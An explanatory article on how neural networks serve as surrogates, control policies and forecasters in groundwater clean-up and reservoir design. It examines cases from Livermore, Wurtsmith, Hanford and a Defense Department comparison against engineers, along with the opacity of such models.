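# Neural networks as engineers in geoscience and hydrology, and designs their builders cannot explain

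## What does it mean for a neural network to design something?

Engineers use hydrology, the study of how water moves over and under the land, to decide where to drill wells, how far to open a dam's gates and when to warn a town of a flood. Since the early 1990s, some engineers have given part of this work to neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Neural networks have helped to place wells that clean polluted groundwater, plan oil fields, propose settings for pumps and gates, and forecast floods. In some tests the results beat those of experienced engineers, but the people who built the systems often cannot explain how the answer was reached. Whether that should worry anyone depends largely on what the network did, because "the network designed it" can describe several different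 arrangements.

### Decisions about water, and the models behind them

A typical design problem is how to clean a polluted aquifer, a layer of water-bearing sediment or rock. One method, called pump-and-treat, is to pump the dirty groundwater out and treat it above ground. In *The Use of Neural Networks and Genetic Algorithms*, Rao and Jamieson (1997) explain that the designer must decide how many wells to drill for drawing water out or putting it back, and where to drill them, so that the pollution falls to a prescribed level in the time allowed at the lowest cost. Engineers call the quantity they want to minimize, here the cost, the objective function. A condition that every acceptable design must meet, here the pollution limit, is a constraint. Oil companies face a similar problem with their own wells.

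Dam operators have to decide again every day how much water to release. *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024) uses Folsom Reservoir in California as its test case. The reservoir holds 1.19 cubic kilometres of water, supplies farms, towns and turbines, and protects Sacramento from floods. In the wet season the operators may have to keep about three fifths of it empty to catch floodwater, following a schedule of maximum levels known as a rule curve. The spillway gates can pass 16,100 cubic metres per second, but the river below can safely take only about 3,700. If the operators hold back too much water, a storm may fill the reservoir, but if they release too much, the irrigation season starts with too little. Operators of city drainage systems make similar choices about valves, and flood forecasters have to choose when to issue a warning.

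For all of this, engineers lean on process-based models, computer models that calculate water flow, storage or transport from physical equations. A reservoir needs only a simple one. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi use the water balance

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Qₜ − Eₜ − Rₜ − Spillₜ

where S is the water in storage, Q the inflow, E the evaporation, R the release and Spill whatever the reservoir cannot hold, all for time step t. Only R is a decision. The rest follows from the weather and from earlier releases.

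Groundwater takes more work to model. MODFLOW, a program the US Geological Survey (USGS) wrote in the early 1980s, divides an aquifer into a grid of blocks. The user enters the properties of the ground in each block and the position and pumping rate of each well. The program then solves the flow equations and returns the water level in each block at each time step. A companion program computes how a dissolved chemical spreads. Modellers also have to calibrate the model by adjusting the inputs until the computed levels agree acceptably with levels measured in wells. The current version, MODFLOW 6, can solve several coupled models at once, according to USGS's *MODFLOW and related programs*.

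A calibrated model lets an engineer test wells that nobody has drilled. The engineer enters a proposed set of wells, runs the model, checks the pollution and the cost, moves a well and runs it again, perhaps a few dozen times, and keeps the best result. This is trial-and-error design, the usual alternative to using a network. The model's simplifications limit both methods. USGS's *California's Central Valley* points out that groundwater models cannot be as detailed or as complex as the real system. A design that performs best in the model has therefore not yet been shown to perform best in the real system.

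### Weighted sums and training

A neural network consists of many small calculations of the same kind, its neurons or nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function g:

y = g(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The outputs of one layer of nodes become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer. In an invented example, x₁ and x₂ are the pumping rates of two wells, 3 and 5 litres per second, the weights are 0.4 and −0.1, b is −0.2, and g replaces every negative number with zero. The node computes 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 and passes on 0.5. If the second well's rate rises to 11 litres per second, the sum falls to −0.1 and the node passes on zero. Replacing negative numbers with zero puts a bend in the node's response, and combining many such bends lets a network approximate very complicated relationships.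 Maier, Galelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploding the myths* that without the bends and the middle layers, a network with one input and one output is an ordinary regression line, with the weight as its slope and b as its intercept.

Until someone trains it, a network is "but an empty vessel", as Shen (2017), in *A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research*, puts it. Training needs a loss function L, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. A common choice squares each error and takes the average. An algorithm works out how L would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

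new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, the usual method, computes the slopes for all the weights by applying the chain rule backwards from the output layer. After many rounds, the developers test the network on examples they held back from training. If it does badly, they change the layout or the training settings and start again, as Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*.

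Maier and colleagues insist that this is what hydrologists have always called calibration, and that seems right as a description of the procedure. But a parameter in MODFLOW represents a physical property of the ground, such as how easily water passes through a layer of sand, while the 0.4 above has no particular meaning. Even a small network with ten inputs, ten middle nodes and one output has 121 such numbers.

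### Surrogate, control policy, forecast

Engineers began using neural networks in groundwater design because they are fast. Testing a single pumping strategy with a process-based model could take several hours on a reasonably fast workstation, according to *Groundwater remediation optimization using artificial neural networks*, a conference paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This was too slow for a search through thousands of strategies, so the laboratory's researchers built a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate the process-based model. They described the method in 1994 in *Optimization of groundwater remediation using artificial neural networks*. They trained the network on runs of the process-based model, with one input for the pumping level of each well and outputs such as cost, clean-up time and whether the site would meet the regulator's goals. A genetic algorithm,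 which keeps, combines and alters the best designs found so far, then searched many more pumping patterns, using the network's predictions to score them.

The design in this case is a pumping pattern. The genetic algorithm chose it using criteria that people had written down, and the network only supplied the scores. Saying that a neural network designed the clean-up is therefore convenient but imprecise.

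A control policy is a rule, here a neural network, that chooses an action, such as today's release, based on the current state of a system (the storage, the inflow, the time of year). Developers build the network, which then sets the release each day, in situations that nobody listed beforehand. Since no table of correct releases exists, developers often train such a network by reinforcement learning. They let it act in a simulated system and adjust its weights so that actions with good results become more likely. For Folsom, Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi paired a network that proposes the release with another that estimates how well the proposal will turn out.

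*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a simpler dam, where the policy has to meet daily water demand without letting the reservoir overflow. The trained policy avoided overflows much more effectively than four simple rules. One of those rules picked releases at random and another always chose the largest release, so the result is evidence that a network can learn to run a simulated dam, but it doesn't show how the network compares with human operators. People also make many of the decisions about these systems before training starts, the most important being how to define the reward. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi mention an earlier experiment with stormwater valves in which performance could depend heavily on how the researchers had formulated the reward.

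A forecasting network predicts a number, such as tomorrow's river flow, so strictly speaking it designs nothing. Today the network is often an LSTM, a type with an internal memory. A person decides whether to issue a warning. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes the judgement of experienced forecasters as a second safeguard, on top of the model. But forecasters have less to base that judgement on when they cannot tell why the model predicts a flood, and the same paper notes that networks sometimes make predictions that conflict with established hydrological knowledge.

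### Which part is obscure?

Engineers call a system a black box when they know its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it turns one into the other. The term does not distinguish between the network's weights, the search for a design and the finished design, though some of these are harder to understand than others.

Anyone with the file can inspect every weight in a neural network, and in that mathematical sense, as Duede (2022) writes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the network is fully transparent. But we lack a translation of the weights into statements about the aquifer or the river. Philosophers differ on whether the training is opaque too. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious in the training procedure, parts of which students often program as an exercise, and locates the opacity in the trained network. Stein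 and Raidl think that training is opaque as well. They grant that its designers have full access to every step, but argue that knowing the update rule is not enough to understand where it leads, because the course of the weights depends on their starting values, the training data and feedback from each update to the next. For example, two training runs on the same data can end with different weights because they started from different ones. The two views are compatible, since a procedure can be simple even when the path the weights take is hard to follow.

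A search can produce a design that is hard to explain even without a neural network. Each step of a genetic algorithm is simple: score the designs, keep the good ones, mix them, alter a few, and score again. After thousands of steps, the log records that the winner scored better than its rivals, but not why. *Using artifical neutral networks and the genetic algorithm to optimize well-field design*, a Livermore report on oil fields, counts this among the method's advantages, because the search is "less restricted by human imagination" than comparing cases one by one and can locate strategies "whose effectiveness is not always obvious to planners". Replacing the network with a more intelligible scorer, such as the slow process-based model, would therefore not make the winning design easier to explain.

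Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes the transparency of an algorithm, of its realisation in code and of a particular run. All three concern the program. A well field, by contrast, is an easily read list of locations and pumping rates. A driller can build from it, and a second engineer can enter the same wells into the process-based model and check whether the pollution falls. Neither has to know why these wells work better than the alternatives, and quite possibly nobody knows.

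When a network learns a control policy, the finished design is its set of weights, which can't be read like a list. An operator can check how much water the network would release today, but someone has to simulate a flood unlike any in its training to find out what it would do in one. When a network produces a forecast, people can read the number but not the reasons for it, and they have to decide whether to issue a warning before they can compare the forecast with what the river does.

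### An old reluctance

Water managers were slow to adopt neural networks. In 2000 the American Society of Civil Engineers' Task Committee on Application of Artificial Neural Networks in Hydrology wrote, in *Artificial Neural Networks in Hydrology. I*, that practising hydrologists were only just becoming aware of them. Research moved faster than practice, and in 2012 *Two decades of anarchy?*, by Abrahart, Anctil and colleagues, called neural network river forecasting a firmly established field.

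*Knowledge Extraction from Trained Neural Network River Flow Models* (2005) lists being a black box as one of the major criticisms of neural networks. In *Dissection of trained neural network hydrologic models for knowledge extraction* (*Water Resources Research*, 2009), Jain and Kumar wrote that networks had shown they could outperform traditional models, but decision makers had not widely adopted them for operational use, "probably" because they were seen as black boxes that ignore physical processes. This explanation is conjecture, since Jain and Kumar studied the insides of trained networks and not the opinions of decision makers.

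In *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems*, Ritter, Corzo and colleagues (2020) write that dam operators generally avoid black-box functions for direct control and prefer tools with a clear connection to the physics of their system. So for five reservoirs in Colombia's Nechí catchment, they replaced such functions with operating rules that had 12 adjustable parameters, including target water levels, and used policy search only to set the parameters' values. Operators can read the resulting rules, but Ritter and colleagues admit that the rules may perform worse than more flexible functions. *Community HydroAgent* still lists limited interpretability as a reason hydrologists hesitate to trust these models.

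Maier and colleagues call the idea that neural networks are black boxes a myth. They argue that the mathematical relationship between any given network's inputs and outputs is known, and that it looks strange to hydrologists only because they are used to models with a separate module for each process. But they concede in the same passage that it is harder to explain how and why a network produces a given output. That is presumably what the critics meant, so the defence is weaker than it sounds.

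They argue more convincingly that modellers who accept the myth "throw" data at a software package, without the care they would take with any other model in choosing inputs, dividing the data and checking the result against physics. A good score on held-back data can't replace that last check, because networks with similar scores have turned out to contain very different relationships between input and output, only some of which agree with what hydrologists know. Maier and colleagues therefore ask modellers to show that a network produces good answers "for the right reasons".

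## How do neural networks design a groundwater clean-up?

A surrogate is easier to check than a flood forecast, because engineers can still run the slow, process-based model it imitates. Rogers, Dowla and Johnson relied on this in the method they developed at Lawrence Livermore between 1992 and 1995. They used a neural network to score very large numbers of well fields, then ran the slow model only for the best ones. Rogers had worked out the core of the method in a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Optimal groundwater remediation using artificial neural networks and the genetic algorithm* (1992). The thesis presents it as an alternative to a conventional search, which needs a new run of the slow model at every step.

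### From sample runs to a well field

Engineers first decide which wells the search may use, what the clean-up has to achieve and which limits every design must respect. Johnson, Ammer and Trick (2000) treat this as a separate step in *Improving Gas Storage Development Planning Through Simulation-Optimization*. It matters because later steps cannot add a location that the engineers left out.

The researchers then run the process-based model on a sample of pumping patterns. The runs don't depend on one another, so the researchers can spread them over many computers, whereas a conventional search needs the result of one run to choose the next pattern. They can also reuse the results. If the price of electricity changes, they have to repeat the search but not the model runs, because the aquifer is still the same.

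Each run becomes a training example for the network. For *Optimization of groundwater remediation using artificial neural networks*, the Livermore researchers produced the examples with a two-dimensional model of an aquifer with several plumes, or bodies of polluted water. They sped up training with the conjugate gradient method, which uses earlier steps to help set the direction of the next one, and removed weights that contributed little.

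The genetic algorithm can now start. If each well is either on or off, a pattern of six wells can be written as six digits, such as 110010. Joining the first half of this string to the second half of another, 001011, gives 110011, a new pattern with features of both. A random change might then switch off the second well. The network scores each new pattern almost instantly.

After the search, the researchers run the best patterns through the original simulation model to confirm that they work. Without this check, the only evidence for the designs would be the network's high ratings.

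The laboratory first used the method outside groundwater on the Pompano oil field in the Gulf of Mexico. The planners wanted to inject water at one to four of 25 candidate places, a choice of 15,275 combinations, to make the most profit over seven years. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team simulated only 550 cases and trained networks to predict the volumes of water, oil and gas. An ordinary calculation turned those volumes into profit. The search found combinations that were predicted to earn more than any of the 550.

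### The objective function and the constraints

In a clean-up, q₁ to qₙ are the pumping rates of the n candidate wells, and q stands for the whole pattern. A typical problem is to

minimize J(q) = construction cost + running cost

subject to

cⱼ(q, T) ≤ c_limit at every checked point j

0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ qᵢ,max for every well i

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q_plant

Here cⱼ is the concentration of the pollutant at point j at the end of the allowed time T, and Q_plant is the amount of water the treatment plant can handle. A genetic algorithm needs a single number for each design, so programmers usually add a penalty to the cost for each broken constraint.

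A real cost function has prices in it. Peralta, Kalwij and Wu, in *Practical Simulation / Optimization Modeling for Groundwater Quality and Quantity Management*, list those for the Blaine Naval Ammunition Depot at Hastings, Nebraska, where their group at Utah State University also competed against a consultant. In thousands of dollars, and with all construction placed at the start for simplicity, they amount to

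J = 400N + 2.5P + Σₜ (415 + 0.81Qₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where N is the number of new wells, P the new treatment and piping capacity in gallons per minute, Qₜ the pumping in year t, also in gallons per minute, and r the discount rate. At these prices a year of pumping 500 gallons a minute costs about as much as drilling a well, so a search will often accept an extra well if it shortens the clean-up. The constraints required a clean aquifer within 30 years, forbade the plumes to leave a containment zone, capped the pumping of each well and ruled out drilling in certain areas.

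A spreadsheet can calculate almost everything in this formula for a proposed pattern. Only the concentrations, and the clean-up time that follows from them, require hours of simulation, so a surrogate has to predict these. The designers keep the prices, limits and preferences outside the network, where anyone can read and change them.

### 28 wells and a hundred million dollars

The Livermore researchers applied the method to a Superfund site, a polluted place on the US government's priority list for clean-up. They had 28 candidate locations for wells and trained their networks on runs of SUTRA, a model of groundwater flow and transport. They searched more than 4 million pumping patterns and took the 250 best. They also studied the trained networks to find out which wells mattered.

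If each of 28 wells is either on or off, there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible patterns. The search covered 4 million of them, or roughly 1.5%. At three hours per run, simulating those one after another would have taken 12 million hours, or about 1,370 years. *Groundwater remediation optimization using artificial neural networks* gives the speedup from the networks as up to a million times, which would cut the 1,370 years to 12 hours, plus the training runs. Simulating the 250 finalists at three hours each takes about a month on one workstation, or a little over three days on ten.

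In *Optimal field-scale groundwater remediation using neural networks and the genetic algorithm* (1993), Rogers, Dowla and Johnson reported results from a Superfund site suggesting that such methods can cut clean-up costs by over a hundred million dollars. This is probably the most striking number in the early literature, but it is hard to interpret because the abstract gives no baseline. If the researchers compared their best pattern with pumping from every candidate well, much of the saving would come from leaving wells out, and a competent engineer would have left some out too. If they compared it with a design that engineers had already refined by hand, the figure would be remarkable. In either case, the figure is a model prediction rather than a measured saving.

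The 1994 paper makes a more modest comparison that is easier to interpret. Its solutions were consistent with those of a more conventional optimization technique. This is good evidence that replacing the slow model with a network did not seriously distort the search's results, at least in a two-dimensional problem that the conventional technique could also handle. It is not evidence that the network's designs were better. The benefit was shorter computing time, which the authors hoped would make larger problems practical.

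### Why a search finds the network's mistakes

A network that is accurate on average can still mislead a search. For any design x, its estimate of the cost is

Ĵ(x) = J(x) + e(x)

where J is the cost according to the full model and e is the network's error. The search picks the design with the smallest Ĵ. That may be a cheap design, or one whose cost the network happens to underestimate. In an invented example, design A costs $50 million and design B $51 million. The network overestimates A by $1 million and underestimates B by $2 million, so B comes out at $49 million against A's $51 million, and the search picks the worse design.

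With two candidates this takes some bad luck, but among 4 million some will almost certainly have very favourable errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest of n errors is on average a little under σ√(2 ln n), or about 5σ for 4 million candidates. If the network is typically wrong by $1 million, one candidate will look about $5 million cheaper than it is.

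The winner isn't necessarily that candidate, because the designs' true costs also affect which one wins. If the true costs are also normally distributed, and spread twice as widely as the errors, the winner's estimated cost is about 2.3σ too low. That error is far larger than the one on an average design, which is what the usual test on held-back examples measures.

A real network makes similar errors on similar patterns, so 4 million candidates contain fewer independent chances of a lucky error than the calculation assumes. But a genetic algorithm doesn't sample at random. When a pattern scores well because of an error, the algorithm breeds similar patterns that share the error. It may also try combinations of wells that the network has learned little about because the training runs hardly covered them.

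Extra pumping costs money, so the cheapest acceptable design tends to only just meet the pollution limit. If the network underestimates the concentration for that design even slightly, the design will leave pollution in the aquifer above the limit.

Running the finalists in the full model partly corrects this by replacing the network's estimates with the model's results, which exposes designs the network rated too highly. But it can't recover a better design that the search discarded early because the network overestimated its cost. Measuring that loss requires running the same search with the full model and comparing the results.

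### Does the loss matter in practice?

Johnson and Rogers (2000), two of the method's developers, made that comparison in *Accuracy of neural network approximators in simulation-optimization*. On two groundwater clean-up problems, they ran searches that called either the full model or a substitute for it. They used simulated annealing, which alters one design at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The results with neural networks as the substitute were consistently comparable to those from the full model. Quality varied more with linear substitutes, which add up a fixed contribution from each input.

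Yan and Minsker (2006) showed in *Optimal groundwater remediation design using an Adaptive Neural Network Genetic Algorithm* that the search can end in a suboptimal design when modellers do all their runs beforehand and fit the surrogate only once. They therefore kept training the network during the search. Their program periodically runs the full model on some of the new designs and uses the results to update the network and correct the genetic algorithm's search. This gives the network new examples from the region the search has reached, including designs it had scored too highly.

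They tried several versions on a hypothetical clean-up and applied the best one to a field-scale case. The method needed 85 to 90% fewer runs of the full model, with no loss in the accuracy of the optimal solutions. That saving is large, but much smaller than Livermore's speed-up might suggest. A search that would have needed 5,000 runs still needs 500 to 750, and some of those can be done only after the search shows where they are useful.

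The two studies are compatible. Johnson and Rogers found that a network trained in advance was good enough for two problems, and Yan and Minsker found that such a network is not always good enough. An engineer with a new site cannot easily tell beforehand whether it will be, so retraining seems safer where the budget allows it.

In the 2026 paper *A multiple surrogate simulation-optimization framework for designing pump-and-treat systems*, Wang, Dou and colleagues modelled a hypothetical aquifer two kilometres square, polluted by five factories with three contaminants. Each design had to place five wells and divide a fixed 8,000 cubic metres of pumping a day among them for ten years. This meant choosing two coordinates and a share of the pumping for each well, or 15 numbers in all. The researchers simulated 1,200 random designs, trained five kinds of surrogate on 1,000 of them and tested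 the surrogates on the other 200. They then ran a genetic algorithm 20 times with each surrogate, checked the resulting designs with the full model and kept the best.

The score to minimize is the sum of the fractions of the three contaminants that remain after ten years, so it would be 300% if nothing were removed. A score of 17.5% means that on average about 6% of each contaminant is left.

| Surrogate | Typical error on held-back designs (percentage points) | Score of the best design in the full model |
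|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 15.0 | 19.2% |
| Kriging (interpolation between known points) | 16.0 | 21.7% |
| Support vector regression | 16.2 | 19.3% |
| Quadratic polynomial | 17.9 | 17.5% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 21.3 | 19.4% |

The neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the polynomial, which ranked fourth in accuracy, led to the best design. Kriging ranked second in accuracy but led to the worst design. The polynomial has 136 coefficients, while the network has eight hidden layers and about 23 million adjustable numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples. The study did not test why the polynomial led to the best design, but its simpler surface may have had fewer false dips where the search could get stuck.

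Chance may also have played a part, since every typical error in the table is far larger than the gap between the best designs. Wang and colleagues ran 200 more searches with the neural network alone and 200 with the set of surrogates. The best design overall scored 16.0% and came from support vector regression, while the neural network's best improved to 16.9%.

A typical search is more telling than the best of many, and most searches failed to beat the best of the 1,200 random designs the team had already simulated, which scored 20.3%. When the genetic algorithm used only the neural network, the most accurate surrogate, 28 of 200 searches (14%) produced a design that beat this score when checked with the full model. With several surrogates, 64 of 200 did. At Pompano, by contrast, the search had improved on the best of the stored runs.

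Wang and colleagues therefore recommend building several surrogates, searching with each, and using the full model to choose among the best designs found. This is sensible but takes more work. Their results come from an artificial aquifer, though, and they did not limit how far the pumping could lower the water table, as a real project would need to.

### A design that became a working system

A groundwater clean-up designed partly with a neural network was put into practice at Wurtsmith, a former air force base in Michigan. The groundwater contained trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent the Air Force had long used to degrease metal, and the related chemical DCE. Peralta's *Remediation Simulation/Optimization Demonstrations* describes how he and Aly designed the pumping in four phases in 1997.

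They first ran random simulations to decide what to optimize. They considered minimizing the cost, maximizing the mass of pollutant removed and minimizing the highest concentrations left behind. They then used a neural network with a genetic algorithm. The objective was to remove as much TCE as possible. Within six years, TCE had to fall below 94 parts per billion and DCE below 230. Total pumping had to stay below the treatment plant's capacity, the blended water could contain no more than 400 parts per billion of the two chemicals, and no well could pump more than the ground around it could sustain.

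The resulting strategy cleaned the plumes in the model but did not necessarily contain them. So in the third phase Peralta and Aly used linear programming, a standard method for problems in which every relationship is a weighted sum, to find the least extra pumping that would keep the pollution from spreading. In the fourth phase they raised the pumping rates by hand, up to the plant's capacity, and obtained a set of options that differed in cost and speed. Peralta calls the result "quasi-optimal". The neural network helped with one of the four phases.

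The Air Force adopted the recommendations. Peralta and colleagues write that, according to people involved with the system, it has operated successfully. This is a second-hand account from the designers, but an independent source is compatible with it. Jasek and West (2000), in *Comparing Cleanup Costs to Risk for Selected USAF Pump and Treat Systems*, tried to forecast when 15 of the Air Force's TCE clean-ups would finish. Concentrations were rising or erratic at eight of them, and three had too little data. Only four showed a steady fall, and two of those were at Wurtsmith, including the one near Mission Drive that Peralta and Aly had worked on. But some of the measurements may be older than the new design, so the fall can't be confidently credited to it.

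Even a good arrangement of wells has limits. Jasek and West cite a 1994 review by the US National Research Council, which found that conventional systems had met their clean-up goals at only 8 of 77 sites. Some of the pollutant sits in silt and clay and seeps out slowly for years, wherever the wells are. Even the target at Wurtsmith, 94 parts per billion of TCE, was almost 19 times the US limit for drinking water.

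### Two tools for Hanford

The method is still in use, with larger networks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has developed two web tools for US Department of Energy clean-up sites, using Hanford in Washington state, where the government produced plutonium for nuclear weapons, as the case study. The clean-up system there began pumping in 2012 and has about 70 wells. The lower aquifer contains more carbon tetrachloride than the engineers expected, and the chemical breaks down more slowly than they had assumed.

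PNNL's *Web-Based Tools for Data-Informed Remedy Optimization* (2025) describes PTOLEMY as a screening tool. It uses a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in images or, here, three-dimensional maps, to estimate how likely a well at each location is to remove more than a chosen amount of pollutant over several years. Engineers can use the resulting map to focus their simulations on promising locations. *Predicting Future Well Performance for Environmental Remediation Design using Deep Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of network on data generated by the Hanford model. The network ranked wells with over 90% accuracy and identified high-performing locations with over 80% accuracy. These figures measure agreement with the process-based model rather than with field conditions.

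OPTIMA designs whole well fields and schedules, much as the Livermore researchers did. Its surrogate is a U-Net, a network first developed to outline structures in medical images. The U-Net predicts each year's map of the plume from the previous year's map, and a genetic algorithm uses these predictions to search for good designs. The algorithm returns a set of designs, each better than the others in some respect, and a person has to choose among them. For example, one design may be faster but remove less pollutant.

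Song, Demirkanli and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Tools for Supporting Pump-and-Treat Optimization at the Hanford Site*, report that the U-Net takes about 0.6 seconds per step on one processor core, while the full simulator takes three to five minutes on eight cores. That makes the U-Net 300 to 500 times faster in elapsed time. They report a speed-up of over 1,000 times, which is correct if one adds up the computing time on every core.

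Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can build up. Over 12 years, the typical error for carbon tetrachloride grew from 0.28 to 1.61 micrograms per litre, nearly half the clean-up limit of 3.4. A search for designs just below the limit could therefore easily choose one that exceeds it. For technetium-99, a radioactive pollutant, the error remained tiny compared with the limit.

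The Hanford demonstration compared OPTIMA's designs with a baseline that used only the existing wells and pumped until 2038. With seven new wells and the same total pumping, OPTIMA found a design that reached the same concentrations two years earlier. With 17 new wells and about a third more pumping capacity, it found one that reached them six years earlier. But almost any sensible new wells would help, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the time saved came from OPTIMA's placement rather than from having more wells. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same number of wells that engineers had placed by hand.

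The team also ran the search with a different objective, removing as much carbon tetrachloride as possible. At the existing capacity, the search then added 11 wells and shortened the clean-up by only one year. This design used four more wells than the one from the first objective and saved less time, because of the change in objective rather than the network. PNNL was still developing OPTIMA in November 2025, and expects site managers to pick designs from its output for more detailed verification.

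## Did these designs beat experienced engineers in a fair test?

The US Defense Department arranged a fair test between 2000 and 2004, under its Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP). Two university teams used search algorithms and a consultancy worked by trial and error, with the same model and goal for each problem at a site. The university teams did better on every problem where the results could be compared, by almost $10 million at one site. But the savings are model predictions, and only one of the two university teams used neural networks, on about half of the problems.

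### Three teams, three sites, nine problems

Richard Peralta's group at Utah State University, which had helped design the Wurtsmith clean-up, used its own program, SOMOS (Simulation/Optimization Modeling System). SOMOS offers genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and tabu search, which keeps a list of recently tried designs to avoid returning to them. It can also train a neural network as a surrogate. Chunmiao Zheng's group at the University of Alabama used MGO (Modular Groundwater Optimizer), which has the same kinds of search but uses simpler fitted formulas as surrogates. The consultancy GeoTrans of New Jersey was the control.

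The organizers screened eleven military clean-ups and chose three sites. Until 1965, workers at Umatilla Chemical Depot in Oregon had washed explosives out of old munitions and drained the water into unlined lagoons, which left RDX and TNT in the groundwater. Tooele Army Depot in Utah had a long plume of TCE from equipment repairs. The Blaine depot in Nebraska, the source of the cost formula given earlier, had several pollutants under about six square miles and no clean-up system yet.

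For each site, the organizers wrote three problems, using prices and limits from the site's staff. They simplified the process-based models so that a run took no more than about two hours and tracked no more than two pollutants. At Blaine, this meant treating five of the six pollutants as one. GeoTrans wrote a program that scored any design and listed the constraints the design broke, and gave the program to the other teams.

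Each team then had about four months per site, starting with Umatilla in March 2001 and ending with Blaine in September 2002. According to ESTCP's *Application of Flow and Transport Optimization Codes to Groundwater Pump-and-Treat Systems* (2004), the teams could not discuss their progress with one another or with anyone at the site. GeoTrans ran about 25 to 80 simulations per problem, while the university teams usually ran thousands.

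The percentages in this table are calculated from the rounded scores beside them. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Problem | Alabama | Utah State | GeoTrans | Improvement on GeoTrans (Alabama, Utah State) | Did Utah State use a neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umatilla 1: cost, existing treatment plant | $1.66M | $1.66M | $2.23M | 26%, 26% | Yes |
| Umatilla 2: cost, larger plant allowed | $1.66M | $1.66M | $2.02M | 18%, 18% | Yes |
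| Umatilla 3: explosives left after 20 years | 0.19 kg | 0.20 kg | 0.38 kg | 50%, 47% | No |
| Tooele 1: cost, limit at the site boundary | $12.67M | $14.14M | $14.63M | 13%, 3% | No |
| Tooele 2: cost, further limits inside the site | $14.45M | No comparable entry | $16.32M | 11%, none | No |
| Tooele 3: cost, with a partial clean-up | Impossible as written | Impossible as written | Impossible as written | None | No |
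| Blaine 1: cost | $45.28M | $40.82M | $50.34M | 10%, 19% | Yes |
| Blaine 2: cost, some water piped to a utility | $24.04M | $18.88M | $28.39M | 15%, 33% | Yes |
| Blaine 3: highest pumping rate (gallons per minute) | 2,737 | 2,139 | 2,879 | 5%, 26% | Unclear |

ESTCP reports improvements of 23% and 15% for the first two Umatilla problems, but its own dollar figures do not support those percentages. It gives the overall range as 5 to 50% in one place and 3 to 50% in another. The 3% is Utah State's result at Tooele, where about $10 million of the cost was the same for every design. Excluding that fixed cost raises the 3% to 11%, which makes Alabama's 5% at Blaine the smallest improvement. ESTCP considers an improvement of about 20% representative.

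### Wells the engineers did not try

At Umatilla, the searches found a design that the engineers had missed. TNT sticks to the soil, while RDX moves easily with the water and had spread much further. The existing system drew about 890 of its 1,120 gallons a minute from one well in the middle of the RDX plume. Both university teams' final designs shut this well and did all the pumping from four wells in the TNT plume. They returned the treated water to the ground south of the RDX, which pushes the RDX towards the same four wells. In the model, this cleans up both explosives in four years.

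GeoTrans kept the RDX well running for the first five years and needed six years. Minsker, Zhang and colleagues (2004) write in *Final Technical Report for Application of Flow and Transport Optimization Codes* that GeoTrans never considered pumping only in the TNT plume. They suggest that preconceptions and the small number of runs can keep a modeller from trying such ideas. The winning design was therefore unexpected, but a hydrologist who has seen it can explain why it works.

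Its advantage in dollars depends on how the trial counted time. *Application of Flow and Transport Optimization Codes to Groundwater Pump and Treat* (Minsker, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) includes the teams' own reports, which break down the costs. GeoTrans's design for the first problem cost $567,000 more than Alabama's, and 90% of that was labour and sampling for two extra years. The cost formula rounded part-years up, so a clean-up that took just over five years cost as much to staff as one that took six. The real difference in clean-up time could be anywhere from just over one year to just under three.

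GeoTrans saw the same effect on the second problem. A promising design left one gallon a minute of the permitted pumping unused, and adding that gallon to a well in the TNT plume cut the clean-up time from five charged years to four. GeoTrans called these steps "somewhat artificial" and doubted that they mattered in practice.

The trial also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Scored by the same formula, the existing Umatilla system would take 17 years and cost $3.84 million. Alabama's report claims a saving of 57%, or $2.17 million, over that system. But GeoTrans achieved $1.61 million of that saving by hand, which leaves $0.57 million for the search. The existing system predated the current model, and its designers had not been trying to minimize this cost. ESTCP rightly calls such comparisons unfair. Livermore's hundred-million-dollar saving may also rest on an unfair comparison.

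### How much did the neural networks contribute?

Only Utah State used neural networks, and only to replace the slow model during a search. Minsker and colleagues list a network for the first two problems at Umatilla and the first two at Blaine, and none at Tooele. For the third Blaine problem, the table of methods in their technical report lists only a genetic algorithm, but the text describes a network as well.

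At Umatilla the network made little difference. Utah State's genetic algorithm had already found good wells and pumping rates with the full model. The team then trained a network to predict how the rates would affect the two explosives, searched again, and checked the resulting "slightly improved" design in the full model. Alabama reached the same $1.66 million by tabu search, without a network. Both teams then found that the design was also the best for the second problem, because a larger treatment plant would not pay for itself.

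The case for networks is stronger at Blaine. One run of its model took about two hours, compared with ten minutes at the other sites, so a fast substitute was more useful. Utah State's design for the first problem cost $4.46 million less than Alabama's. But Alabama also used a surrogate for that problem, a quadratic formula fitted to the pumping rates, so the result doesn't show how a network compares with the full model.

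The teams also divided up the problem differently. Alabama chose the pumping rates one five-year period at a time, without considering later periods, while Utah State chose the rates for all six periods together. Alabama's pumping started lower than Utah State's, at 1,968 gallons a minute against 2,486, and ended higher, at 3,750 against 3,378. Planning one period at a time could easily produce this pattern, by saving money early and leaving more pollution to deal with later. The teams also chose different wells, 15 for Alabama and 10 for Utah State.

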